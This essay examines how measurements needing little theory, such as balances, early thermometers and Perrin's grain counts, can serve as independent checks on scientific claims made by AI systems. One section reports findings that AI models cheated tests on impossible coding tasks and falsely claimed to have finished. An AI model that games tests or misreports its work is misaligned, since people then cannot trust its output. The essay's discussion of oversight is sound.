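# Measurements that need little theory, as checks people can make on AI-generated science

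## What a low-theory measurement is and why it could check an AI's science

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose new materials, chemical reactions, drugs, weather forecasts and physical laws faster than people can follow the reasoning behind them. People can check a proposal without following its reasoning by comparing it with something they can measure themselves. This works best with a low-theory measurement, which people can interpret using little theory, none of it disputed in the case at hand. An anchor is a measured fact that people can obtain and interpret without relying on the theory or AI system they are checking.

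Consider a white powder that has just come out of a laboratory furnace. To weigh it, a chemist puts it on one pan of a balance and adds standard weights to the other pan until the beam is level. The chemist has to assume that the two arms are equally long and that the weights have kept their mass, and not much besides. Finding the powder's crystal structure, the pattern in which its atoms repeat, takes far more. The chemist sends X-rays of wavelength λ into the powder and records the angles at which they emerge strongly. Bragg's law,

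nλ = 2d sin θ,

converts each angle into a distance d between layers of atoms, where 2θ is the angle through which the beam has turned and n is a whole number. A list of distances is not yet an arrangement of atoms, though. Somebody has to propose an arrangement, calculate the pattern it would produce, and adjust the details until the calculated pattern fits the recorded one. A wrong arrangement can sometimes fit quite well.

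The weight is much easier to trust but much less informative. A sample of any powder can weigh three grams, and the chemist presumably wanted to identify this one. Much of the difficulty with anchors comes from that trade-off.

### How theory gets into a reading

Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when its meaning or reliability depends on theoretical assumptions. Norwood Hanson argued in 1958 that even seeing is theory-laden, and the same is true of instrument readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) uses the example of a patient's thermometer. A reading of 39 °C is evidence of fever only if a thermometer of that kind, used in that way, reaches a temperature close to the patient's. The reading depends on this assumption even if the nurse has never thought about it.

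Thomas Kuhn, who made the idea famous in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, relied on a psychological experiment. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some of them in the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. People reported seeing the ordinary red card and noticed something odd only after repeated showings. Kuhn inferred that scientists with rival theories may see different things in the same apparatus. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because its subjects saw each card only briefly, while a chemist can look at a balance for as long as necessary. Votsis (2018), in *Theory-ladenness*, also cites the psychologists Brewer and Lambert, who pointed out that experiments of this type use stimuli that are ambiguous, degraded or hard to judge.

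The French physicist Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, found a deeper difficulty. In physiology, he allowed, an experimenter can leave theory at the laboratory door: cut a nerve root, watch which part of the body stops moving, and write down what happened. A physicist cannot, because without theory nobody can adjust a single instrument or interpret what it shows. So a physicist who tests a hypothesis H also relies on other assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, and the predicted observation follows only from all of them together. If the observation fails to appear, logic gives

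not (H and A₁ and … and Aₙ),

which means that at least one of them is false. It does not follow that H is the false one.

Duhem discussed two cases from optics. Franz Neumann had held that polarised light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener reasoned that a beam reflected at 45° from glass should then interfere with the incoming beam and leave light and dark bands on a photographic plate. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the plate darkens with the intensity of the light, and that the intensity is the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis can be kept if intensity is measured by potential energy instead. In the other case, Isaac Newton's theory that light is a stream of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault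 found that it travels more slowly. Duhem accepted Foucault's result but denied that it ruled out projectiles as such, since the prediction also rested on Newton's assumptions about how water attracts and repels them.

A low-theory measurement closes only one of these two loopholes. Wiener's critics could dispute what a dark patch on the plate stands for, and a reading that needed less interpretation would have left them less room to do so. In Foucault's case, the loophole was between the theory and its prediction, so no improvement to the measurement could have closed it.

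That second gap may matter less to somebody checking an AI system than it did to Duhem. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to find the diseased organ without taking the patient apart, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can remove the wheels and examine them one by one. Somebody deciding whether to rely on an AI system's claim may only need to know that there is a fault, without locating it. If the system predicted a definite reading, and a balance that nobody disputes gives another, then the claim or an assumption behind the prediction is wrong. That is reason enough not to build on the claim yet, even before anyone finds the faulty part.

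Duhem's thesis is also narrower than its reputation suggests. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine, not Duhem, held that people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, Duhem claimed only that a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is wrong, and only for sciences that have replaced direct facts with instrument readings. Where people can still work with fairly direct facts, a failed prediction can leave few assumptions to question.

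### Little theory and independent theory

A measurement is independent of the claim it tests if its possible errors do not come from the same source as the claim's errors. Independence is easy to confuse with needing little theory, but a measurement can have either property without the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a dispute in early nuclear physics over a measurement that needed almost no theory but still wasn't independent of the theory being tested. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson ran similar experiments to find out whether certain elements break up and emit charged particles under radioactive bombardment. In both laboratories, people watched a screen for faint flashes. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from silicon and some other elements, and Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick then visited Pettersson's laboratory and had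 the assistants watch the screen while he secretly switched the equipment between its normal state and one in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Counting flashes is a very simple measurement, but the counts plausibly followed what the assistants expected to see, and those expectations came from the theory under test. Chadwick's control required no view about silicon, so both sides could accept it.

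Conversely, a reading can need a great deal of theory and still be independent. The philosopher Ian Hacking considered a pattern of dots that appears under two microscopes based on quite different physical principles. Each microscope has its own sources of error, so if the dots were an artefact, it would be a preposterous coincidence for both to show them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* endorses the argument but adds that scientists often have only one kind of apparatus. They then need other safeguards, such as calibration, which means first checking that the apparatus reproduces something already known.

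Duhem had noticed that chemists and physiologists get a similar independence by using instruments whose theory comes from physics, such as the thermometer or the galvanometer (which measures electric current). He thought this made little logical difference, since everyone takes some group of theories on faith. That seems right as logic, but whose theories are taken on faith matters a good deal for settling a dispute, because people who disagree about nerves seldom disagree about how a galvanometer works.

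A measurement can catch an AI system's errors by being independent of the system, and that independence is easier to check when the measurement needs little theory. If a reading rests on three assumptions, people can write them down and see that none came from the AI system, but if it rests on three hundred, they have to take its independence largely on trust.

### A scale of dependence on theory

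Measurements differ by degree in how much theory they need. A rough ordering runs as follows.

| How people get the reading | Example | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| By looking or counting | Whether a candle in a closed jar still burns | Attentive observers who do not see what they expect |
| By comparison with a standard | Weighing on a balance | Equal arms, and weights that have kept their mass |
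| From an instrument whose theory nobody in the case disputes | A mercury thermometer in a trial of a fever drug | How mercury expands as it warms |
| By working back from a signal through many models | A brain scan that maps neural activity | How protons emit radio signals, how blood oxygen alters them, how oxygen follows the firing of neurons, and the statistics that join these steps |
| By interpreting a signal with the theory under test | Masses of merging black holes, inferred with general relativity and used to test general relativity | The disputed theory itself |

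A measurement's row in the table depends on what is in dispute as well as on the instrument. A mercury thermometer works well in a drug trial, but it moves to the bottom row if the dispute is about how mercury expands. A learned instrument converts its raw signal into a reported value using a model fitted to training data by machine learning. It belongs with the brain scanner at best, and in the bottom row if its training data came from the theory or AI system being checked.

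Even the measurements in the bottom row, which look circular, can test the theory they assume if the result could have gone against it. Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil, assumed from the start that charge comes in equal units. But as the philosopher James Woodward has argued, the drops might still have shown no single stable value. Testing the theory is harder with gravitational waves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways physicists do it. They subtract the signal that general relativity leads them to expect and check whether the remainder looks like plain noise. They also estimate the properties of the merging bodies separately from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal, since a disagreement could mean that the theory fails there. These are real tests, but only specialists can run or judge them,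 so they are poor checks for anyone else to rely on.

### The objection that no observation is free of theory

Some philosophers would distrust the whole scale because it seems to treat theory as a contaminant. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2024) attacks the "theory-free ideal", the belief that science should minimise or even eliminate the influence of theory. Andrews holds that nobody can meet this ideal and that pursuing it does damage. The main target is the claim that machine learning (ML) finds patterns in data without any theory and will therefore transform science. Andrews uses "theory" broadly, for any background knowledge and any prior idea of what the thing under study is like. In that sense even weighing depends on a lot of theory, because the chemist has to know that damp powder weighs more than dry powder, that a hot dish stirs the air around the pan, and that mass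 is worth measuring.

Most of this can be granted. Checking a claim against anchors requires only that the theory behind the reading is not the theory in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies by asking what harm there is in the assumptions behind a result if they are correct.

The encyclopedia's best example is an eighteenth-century dispute in chemistry. Joseph Priestley believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier came to believe that they combine with oxygen. Priestley taught Lavoisier a test for gases. The experimenter runs a sample of gas into a graduated tube standing upside down in water, notes the water level, adds nitric oxide (which Priestley called "nitrous air"), and notes the level again. Priestley took the change in level as a measure of phlogiston and Lavoisier, after abandoning phlogiston, took it as a measure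 of free oxygen, but they went on reporting the same levels. They also gave similar figures for how long a mouse survived or a candle burned in a closed jar.

Votsis argues that if observers with different theories converge on the same judgement, the best explanation is that the judgement is true, since their theories would otherwise have led them to disagree. Votsis also says that convergence does not guarantee truth. The water levels show why that caution is needed, because observers agreed only on the level. Priestley could repeat his measurement perfectly but for years had the wrong name for what it measured.

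An assumption that both sides share gives neither of them grounds to reject the reading, but if it is false, it misleads both. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and Albert Michelson set out to measure the Earth's speed through it. His instrument showed no sign of the expected effect, and physicists eventually counted that result against the aether. A shared mistake does not always show up in the readings this way.

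### Why AI makes the matter pressing

Scientists often investigate questions nobody has answered yet, so they can't check their results against known answers. They avoid going wrong partly because people can see which ideas solve a practical problem or correctly predict an experiment, and which do not. When AI systems produce research in bulk, it becomes tempting to judge the results by whether they agree with one another or whether expert reviewers approve of them, because both are easier to check.

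Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, explain why neither is good evidence in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Copies of an AI system share their weights (the numbers set in training), their training data and their training process, so their errors tend to coincide. Suppose ten AI-written papers support a conclusion, and each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If instead each paper's chance of error comes entirely from one assumption they all share, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in five. Votsis's argument from convergence doesn't help here, because it needs observers whose commitments differ.

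Approval is also a weak check because developers train AI systems partly on human feedback. Where human judgement is systematically wrong, training favours work that looks right to the judges, so the mistakes that survive are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Some evidence of a related tendency comes from coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Bowkis and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on such tasks 45% of the time, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Both companies have since released newer models. The cheating was easy to count because the tasks were known to have no honest solution, but people reviewing a claimed new compound or physical law don't know in advance whether the claim can be true.

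It is uncertain how far the argument applies to chemistry or physics, because alignment research has unusually poor feedback. The same paper grants that repeated testing corrects errors well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* In some research, people only need to see whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes biology and physics, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes, and their record is good. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they have little to rely on except thinking about the question, and their record is much weaker.

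AI proposals for materials, drugs and forecasts are mostly normal science, which is encouraging. But deciding whether a hypothesis fits the data still takes judgement, often an expert's. Carlsmith doubts that average online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even with AI help. An anchor reduces the judgement to a much smaller one, such as comparing the 3.1 grams a system predicted with the 2.6 grams shown on a balance.

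### What agreement with measurements leaves open

If the balance had read 3.1 grams, the claim would have passed a test but might still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009) illustrates this with somebody who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The bill rules out six oranges, but it allows one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, among other combinations. This is called underdetermination, which means that the available facts are compatible with more than one theory. Rereading the bill wouldn't narrow the options, but a different kind of fact can settle the question. If a is the number of apples and r the number of oranges, the bill gives a + 2r = 10. Suppose somebody also counts eight pieces of fruit, so a + r = 8. Subtracting gives r = 2, so a = 6.

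The philosophers Hoefer and Rosenberg insist on distinguishing underdetermination, which concerns rival theories that all succeed, from Duhem's problem of which assumption to blame when a test fails. They state underdetermination in its most ambitious form, as a thesis about complete theories of the world that contradict one another but are all empirically adequate. An empirically adequate theory agrees with everything observable, including what nobody has yet observed. Bas van Fraassen, the philosopher most associated with the idea, counts something as observable if creatures like us would observe it if it were in front of us. The moons of Jupiter qualify because astronauts could go and look at them, but things too small for the naked eye do not. Many philosophers find this criterion too strict.

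People checking an AI system don't need to settle where the line falls, because wherever it falls, no finite set of anchors can establish empirical adequacy. They can only establish agreement with everything observed so far, which is weaker, and which an AI system may achieve simply because its developers fitted it to those observations. The most informative anchors are therefore held-back measurements, which are facts that people keep from the theory's maker, human or AI, until the maker has committed to a prediction.

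These points can be summarized as four questions to ask of any case, and the powder from the furnace is an easy example. Suppose an AI system claims that the furnace has turned a batch of pure, dry calcium carbonate entirely into lime (calcium oxide). The reaction releases carbon dioxide, and the atomic masses imply that a complete conversion reduces the batch's weight by 44%.

- What do people read off directly? Two weights, one from before the heating and one from after it.
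- What theory does the reading need? For the weights, only what the balance needs. To get from the weights to the claim, people also need the atomic masses of calcium, carbon and oxygen, which nobody here disputes and which did not come from the AI system.
- Who can repeat it? Anyone with a balance, a furnace and some of the original batch.
- What false theory would still pass? One possibility is that the batch was damp, so that part of the 44% was water and some of the carbonate is still there. Weighing the powder a hundred times would not reveal this, but drying the next sample before heating it probably would.

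## Thermometers built before there was a theory of heat

Scientists had trustworthy thermometers before they agreed about what heat was. Around 1800, several leading theories attributed heat to a material substance called caloric, according to NYU's lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. Others thought heat was motion. Count Rumford, quoted in the same notes, argued in 1798 that friction seems to produce heat without limit, and that no body could supply an unlimited amount of a substance. The dispute was still open in the 1840s, when the French physicist Victor Regnault showed, without relying on either theory, that air thermometers agreed with each other to within 0.3 °C up to about 340 °C.

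### From touch to fixed points

People first judged hot and cold by touch, which is a poor guide. *Temperature in and out of equilibrium* (2017) points out that metal feels colder than wood at the same temperature, because the sensation depends partly on how fast heat flows through the skin.

The earliest instruments used air. The 1842 Encyclopaedia Britannica describes a glass tube with a large glass ball at one end and the other end standing in an open vessel. As the air in the ball warms, it expands and pushes the liquid in the tube down. An instrument like this, with no numbered scale, is called a thermoscope, and it shows which of two rooms is warmer but not by how much. The user has to assume little more than that air expands when it warms, which anyone can check by touch in obvious cases such as a fire and a bucket of snow. Once people trusted the instrument in those cases, they could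 trust it over their hands with the wood and the metal.

Comparing readings from different instruments was harder. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained, in a passage quoted in NYU's notes, that each workman marked thermometers to his own standard. Makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. A thermoscope can test a candidate without any numbers, because the liquid should return to the same mark each time the event happens.

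Boiling water turned out to be a troublesome candidate. In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee of seven, including Henry Cavendish and the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc, to study the fixed points. Heberden, Planta and colleagues, in *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society* (1777), wrote that even the best makers placed the boiling point two or three degrees Fahrenheit apart. They found two main causes. Water boils at a higher temperature when the air pressure is higher, by about 1.6 °F for each inch on the barometer. Some makers also heated the bulb but left the mercury in the stem cooler. Mercury expands by about 1/11,500 of its volume per degree Fahrenheit, so if 180 degrees' worth of mercury is 100 °F too cool, the thermometer reads too low by

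180 × 100 / 11,500 ≈ 1.6 °F.

The committee got steadier readings by holding the bulb in the steam above the water, in a nearly closed pot. The depth of the water and the speed of boiling then hardly affected the reading. Readings in steam still varied from day to day, usually by no more than a quarter of a degree, and the committee admitted it did not know why. According to the University of Cambridge's *Royal Society committee on thermometry*, the committee's lasting contribution was to replace boiling water with steam as the standard.

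De Luc also suspected that dissolved air was confusing the results, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive the air out. This made the problem worse. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, reports from Chang's book that the airless water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. Air, dust and other impurities make ordinary water boil more readily. People therefore had to create a fixed point by specifying the pressure, the vessel and the thermometer's position. They worked out much of that specification by trial and error, without a modern theory of how bubbles form.

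### The problem of nomic measurement

Two fixed points are not enough to define a temperature scale, because thermometers filled with different liquids give different readings between those points. A maker can mark 0 where the liquid stands in melting ice and 100 where it stands in steam, then divide the gap into a hundred equal parts. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26.

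Equal divisions are correct only if the liquid expands by the same amount for each degree. Chang calls the difficulty of finding this out the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means concerned with laws). To infer a quantity X, here the temperature, from an observable quantity Y, here the height of the liquid, people need a law, X = f(Y). To find f by experiment, they would have to compare values of X with values of Y, but they can't get values of X without a thermometer, and a second thermometer would raise the same problem.

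De Luc thought he could avoid this circularity by mixing water. If equal weights of water at the freezing and boiling points are mixed and no heat escapes, the temperature of the mixture should be exactly halfway between the two. The temperatures of other mixtures can be calculated from their proportions. On De Luc's scale, which ran from 0 to 80, a mixture with a calculated temperature of 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

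De Luc's arithmetic assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, which caloric theorists disputed. John Dalton noted that hot and cold water shrink slightly when they mix. He believed that shrinking reduces water's capacity for caloric, which would make the mixture hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy's version of the theory implied that the mixture would be cooler than calculated. Settling the question meant measuring how much heat water absorbs per degree at different temperatures, which required a thermometer they could trust.

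Pierre-Simon Laplace argued for using air in thermometers. In his theory, a gas exerts pressure because the caloric in its molecules repels other caloric, so that P = K₁ρ²c², where ρ is the gas's density, c is the free caloric in each molecule and K₁ is a constant. He took temperature to be the density of free caloric in the space between molecules, which gave T = K₂ρc², where K₂ is another constant. Combining the two equations gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT, so the volume of a gas at constant pressure is proportional to its temperature. This is very close to the modern gas law, though physicists have abandoned caloric. But the argument depended on caloric, so it gave people who doubted caloric at the time no reason to prefer air.

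### Regnault's test

Regnault asked only whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other in the same conditions. Chang calls this property comparability. If two thermometers of the same type give different readings in the same bath, we can tell that at least one is wrong without a theory of heat.

For mercury, Regnault varied the glass. A glass bulb expands as well as the mercury inside it, and some kinds of glass expand more than others. NYU reproduces his figures of 1847 from Chang's book. All the thermometers agreed at 100 °C, but above that the mercury ones drifted apart (readings in °C):

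| Glass of the mercury thermometer | Air thermometer at 150 | Air at 200 | Air at 250 | Air at 300 | Air at 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |
| Ordinary | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
| Green | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
| Swedish | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |

In the last column, the readings of the two mercury thermometers differ by 6.5 °C, so people can see the problem without trusting the air thermometer.

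Regnault compared two thermometers filled with air at different densities. At the freezing point, the air pressure was 763 mm of mercury in one and 583 mm in the other. The largest gap he found between their readings was 0.29 °C, in the hottest comparison, where they read 339.68 °C and 339.39 °C. But a thermometer filled with sulphurous acid gas, now called sulphur dioxide, read almost 3 °C below an air thermometer at about 320 °C. For temperatures above 100 °C, Regnault decided to use only air thermometers.

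His air thermometers did depend on mercury in one place, the thin tubes of the apparatus, which also held some air. He measured the temperature of that air with mercury thermometers. Despite the apparent circularity, a mistake in those measurements could have changed the final reading only slightly, because the amount of air was small and mercury and air thermometers agree well at the moderate temperatures of the tubes.

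### What the test left open

Regnault's test relied on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify this principle. But people who thought heat was a fluid, caloric, and people who thought it was motion could both accept it, so neither side could reject the result for depending on the other's theory. The test used no other significant assumption about heat, which left little room for Duhem's problem of which assumption to blame when a test fails. De Luc's test, by contrast, could have gone wrong because heat escaped or because the amount of heat needed to warm water by one degree varied.

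Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Suppose somebody relabels every air thermometer, replacing each reading t with t²/100. The marks at 0 and 100 stay where they are, but 50 becomes 25. Thermometers that agreed before will still agree, so the test cannot show which labels are right. Regnault was also somewhat lucky to get a clear answer, because two types of thermometer might each have passed while disagreeing with each other, or every type might have failed. According to NYU's notes, he did not establish that air expands evenly, and he tested it only up to about 340 °C. Retraining a machine-learning model several times and checking that the copies agree is a similar test, with the same weakness.

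Regnault had good grounds for rejecting mercury at high temperatures, but his only argument for air was that it had done better than the alternatives. Chang argues that measurement often improves without any stronger justification than this, through a process called epistemic iteration. People adopt a standard that they cannot yet prove correct, use it to make a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. They had already done this when they accepted the thermoscope on the evidence of touch and then used it to correct touch.

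The freezing point of mercury is a later example. When Cavendish designed an experiment to find it, he had to assume that mercury keeps contracting regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later made a very cold paste of solid carbon dioxide and ether, and used it to compare an air thermometer, a thermocouple (which produces a voltage that depends on temperature) and several alcohol thermometers. They all gave a freezing point of around −40 °C. Nobody had proved any of these instruments reliable at such temperatures but, as with Hacking's two microscopes, their agreement is decent evidence to the extent that their makers had calibrated them separately.

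More than 150 years passed between Halley's complaint and Regnault's tables, and today's weather station thermometers benefit from the work done in that time. If an AI system makes a claim in a field with no comparable instrument, people probably can't produce one quickly to check it.

### What Kelvin's theory added

The British physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought Regnault had solved the practical problem but not the theoretical one. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), he complained that the air scale still depended on one particular gas at one particular pressure. He wrote that it was strictly "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He wanted a scale that did not depend on any substance. Comparing thermometers could not provide one, because every thermometer contains some substance.

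Thomson based his temperature scale on Sadi Carnot's theory of engines. An engine does work by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one, much as a water wheel does by letting water fall. Carnot had argued that in a perfect engine the work obtained from a unit of heat depends only on the two temperatures, and not on whether the engine uses air or steam. Thomson therefore defined one degree as the drop in temperature over which a unit of heat does a fixed amount of work.

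At that point he still thought it probably impossible to convert heat into work. In the water-wheel picture, all the heat that enters the engine comes out again at the bottom. James Joule's experiments pointed the other way, and Thomson, in *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* (1852), began from evidence that heat is motion. Two years later, Joule and Thomson, in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion*, published a new definition. If a perfectly reversible engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, then

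T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

Neither definition depends on a particular substance, yet they give different numbers. By the later theory, the 1848 scale follows the logarithm of the 1854 one. Joule and Thomson put the freezing point of water at about 273.7 degrees above absolute zero. If both scales run from 0 at freezing to 100 at boiling, a body at 50 on the 1854 scale is therefore at

100 × ln(323.7/273.7) / ln(373.7/273.7) ≈ 54

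on the 1848 scale. Theory freed the scale from any particular substance but still left physicists a choice of scale, and they made it partly for convenience. The 1854 version stayed much closer to existing thermometers.

Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so Joule and Thomson needed another way to compare their scale with a real thermometer. They forced air through a tight plug of cotton or silk and found that it cooled by about 0.26 °C for each atmosphere of pressure it lost. An ideal gas would not have cooled. From this small effect and Regnault's data on air, they calculated how far the air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. It was off by less than 0.05 °C between 0 and 100 °C, and by about 0.4 °C at 300 °C. *T Falls Apart* (2023), a paper on the concept of temperature, gives a deviation from an ideal gas thermometer of only about 0.6 °C at 1000 °C. Regnault could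 not have known that the air thermometer was this accurate.

Joule and Thomson pointed out that even a record of a gas's pressure in every possible state is not enough to determine absolute temperature. A physicist also has to measure an effect involving heat, such as the cooling of a gas forced through a porous plug, and interpret it with a theory of how heat relates to work. This dependence on theory made the absolute scale more vulnerable to changes in theory than Regnault's readings were. When Thomson gave up the idea that heat passes through an engine undiminished, he revised his definition of temperature, but he could keep using Regnault's data.

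## Tabletop physics from counting grains to testing gravity

Joule and Thomson's temperature scale assumed that heat is motion but didn't specify what was moving. Most physicists came to think it was molecules. In the early 1900s, a few prominent scientists, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, still regarded molecules as a convenient fiction because nobody had seen one. The French physicist Jean Perrin convinced most of them by making thousands of counts of grains of painter's pigment under a microscope. Later experiments that fit in one room have measured gravity between metal cylinders and tested whether the electron's charge is lopsided, but they need much more theory than Perrin's did.

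### Counting grains in water

Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, started from a glass of water, which looks still to the naked eye. Under a microscope, tiny grains in the water never stop jittering. Perrin thought that collisions with water molecules caused this jittering, called Brownian motion. If so, a cloud of grains should get thinner with height, as air does, because gravity pulls the grains down while their motion keeps spreading them out. A grain of resin is vastly heavier than an air molecule, so the cloud should thin out over a fraction of a millimetre instead of several kilometres.

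Perrin made his grains from gamboge, a yellow resin that painters used as a pigment. He rubbed it in water and spun the mixture in a centrifuge, over and over, until he had grains of nearly equal size. He put a drop of the mixture in a glass cell a tenth of a millimetre deep. His microscope had such a shallow focus that it showed only the grains in one thin layer, and he could move that layer up or down. The grains moved too much for him to count many at once, so he narrowed the view until it held only a few and noted their number at regular intervals. In one series, with grains 0.212 µm in radius (a µm is a thousandth of a millimetre), he counted about 13,000 grains at four heights:

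| Height above the bottom (µm) | 5 | 35 | 65 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grains, with the lowest layer set to 100 | 100 | 47 | 22.6 | 12 |
| A series that falls by the same fraction at each step | 100 | 48 | 23 | 11.1 |

The work up to this point uses hardly any theory. The number of grains roughly halves every 30 µm, and someone who did not believe in molecules could have repeated the counts and got the same result.

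To get from the counts to molecules, Perrin needed a reason why the grains do not all sink. The chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff had found that dissolved molecules exert the same pressure as a gas would. According to the editors of the Einstein Papers, Perrin recognised that this could also hold for grains in a suspension. The pressure is then P = nRT/N. Here n is the number of grains per unit of volume, R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole (32 grams of oxygen, for example). In a thin layer of thickness dh, the difference in pressure between bottom and top has to support the weight of the grains. If each grain has a weight w after subtracting the buoyancy of the water, then

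(RT/N) dn = −n w dh, which gives n = n₀ exp(−N w h / RT).

This is the exponential law that the counts follow. A gamboge grain of that radius has a volume of 4.0 × 10⁻²⁰ m³ and is denser than water by about 0.207 g/cm³, so w is about 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons. The counts fell from 100 to 12 over 90 µm, and RT is about 2,436 joules per mole at 20 °C. Therefore

N = RT ln(100/12) / (w h) = (2,436 × 2.12) / (8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 9.0 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 7.1 × 10²³.

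Perrin also used larger grains of another resin, mastic, with a radius of 0.52 µm. At four levels 6 µm apart, he counted 1,880, 940, 530 and 305 grains. These grains weigh about 4.5 times as much in water as the gamboge ones, and their number halves about every 7 µm instead of every 30 µm. The same calculation gives an N of about 6.8 × 10²³. So two different sets of counts give nearly the same N, as they should if N is a property of molecules that doesn't depend on the resin.

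Both values are somewhat too high. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), which lists the values recommended by the international committee CODATA, gives Avogadro's number as exactly 6.02214076 × 10²³. The value is exact because it has been part of the definition of the units of measurement since 2019. The gamboge result is about 18% higher.

Perrin also had to know the size of the grains, which was probably a weaker point than the counting. The lecture slides *Avogadro number* list direct counting and Stokes's law as the two ways he found it. Stokes's law relates a ball's radius to the speed at which it sinks through a liquid. Critics questioned whether the law held for such small grains, and Perrin then checked it. A grain's weight depends on the cube of its radius, so underestimating the radius by little more than 5% would alone explain the 18%.

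### Many routes to one number

Perrin could also get N by following individual grains. Albert Einstein had shown in 1905 that a grain of radius a, in a liquid of viscosity η, should wander in a time t by an average squared distance of

⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN)

along any one direction. The textbook publisher eCampusOntario reproduces three of Perrin's tracks, for grains of radius 0.52 µm whose positions he marked every 30 seconds. The equation predicts steps of about 5 µm in that time, which are easy to see. Perrin checked that the squared distance grew in proportion to time, and then used the equation to calculate N. The equation itself did not rest on a single argument. As *Einstein, Perrin, and Avogadro's Number* explains, Einstein derived it from osmotic pressure, by averaging over many grains, whereas Paul Langevin applied Newton's second law to one grain and averaged over many intervals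 of time.

By 1913 Perrin had collected thirteen ways to calculate Avogadro's number. They drew on the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky, the light from hot bodies, the charge on ions and the helium that radium gives off, as well as on grains in water. The results ran from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³. If there were no molecules, it would be hard to explain why the colour of the sky and the heights of resin grains in water should give similar values. This is Hacking's argument about the two microscopes, applied to thirteen methods. Ostwald announced in 1909 that he now accepted atoms, but Duhem, who died in 1916, was never persuaded. Perrin received the Nobel Prize in 1926.

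Some philosophers think the agreement proved less than Perrin claimed. Van Fraassen argued in 2009 that Perrin had given the molecular theory an "empirical grounding", meaning that people could now measure the theory's quantities by methods the theory itself provides, and that those methods agreed. A good theory needs this, but in van Fraassen's view it doesn't show that molecules exist, because every route uses the theory to get from the observation to N. This fits his view that science aims only at empirical adequacy, and people who don't share that view have less reason to withhold belief in molecules. The dispute matters little for somebody checking an AI system's theory, who mostly wants to know whether its next prediction will hold. Agreement between thirteen routes is good evidence of that whether or not van Fraassen is right.

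In a 2020 book on Perrin, George Smith and Raghav Seth raised a more specific problem, which is that the counts measure an energy. In the gamboge series, wh divided by ln(100/12) is about 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is two-thirds of the average kinetic energy of a grain. To get Avogadro's number, N, from this, Perrin had to assume that a water molecule has the same average kinetic energy as a grain. That assumption became harder to defend between 1908 and 1913, because experiments on radioactivity and on the charge of ions gave values of N roughly 10% lower than Perrin's. The assumption turned out to be correct, but with values of N ranging from 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³, a real difference in energy between grains and molecules could have gone unnoticed.

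An AI system could propose a false theory in which water is a continuous fluid, with no molecules, that for some reason shakes every object in it with an average energy proportional to the temperature. With the right constant, the theory would predict Perrin's counts at every height and for every size of grain, as well as the wandering of single grains. More experiments with grains in water would therefore do little to refute it. The evidence against it would come from measurements that don't involve grains, such as counting the particles that radium emits.

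### Cavendish's balance and the gravitational constant

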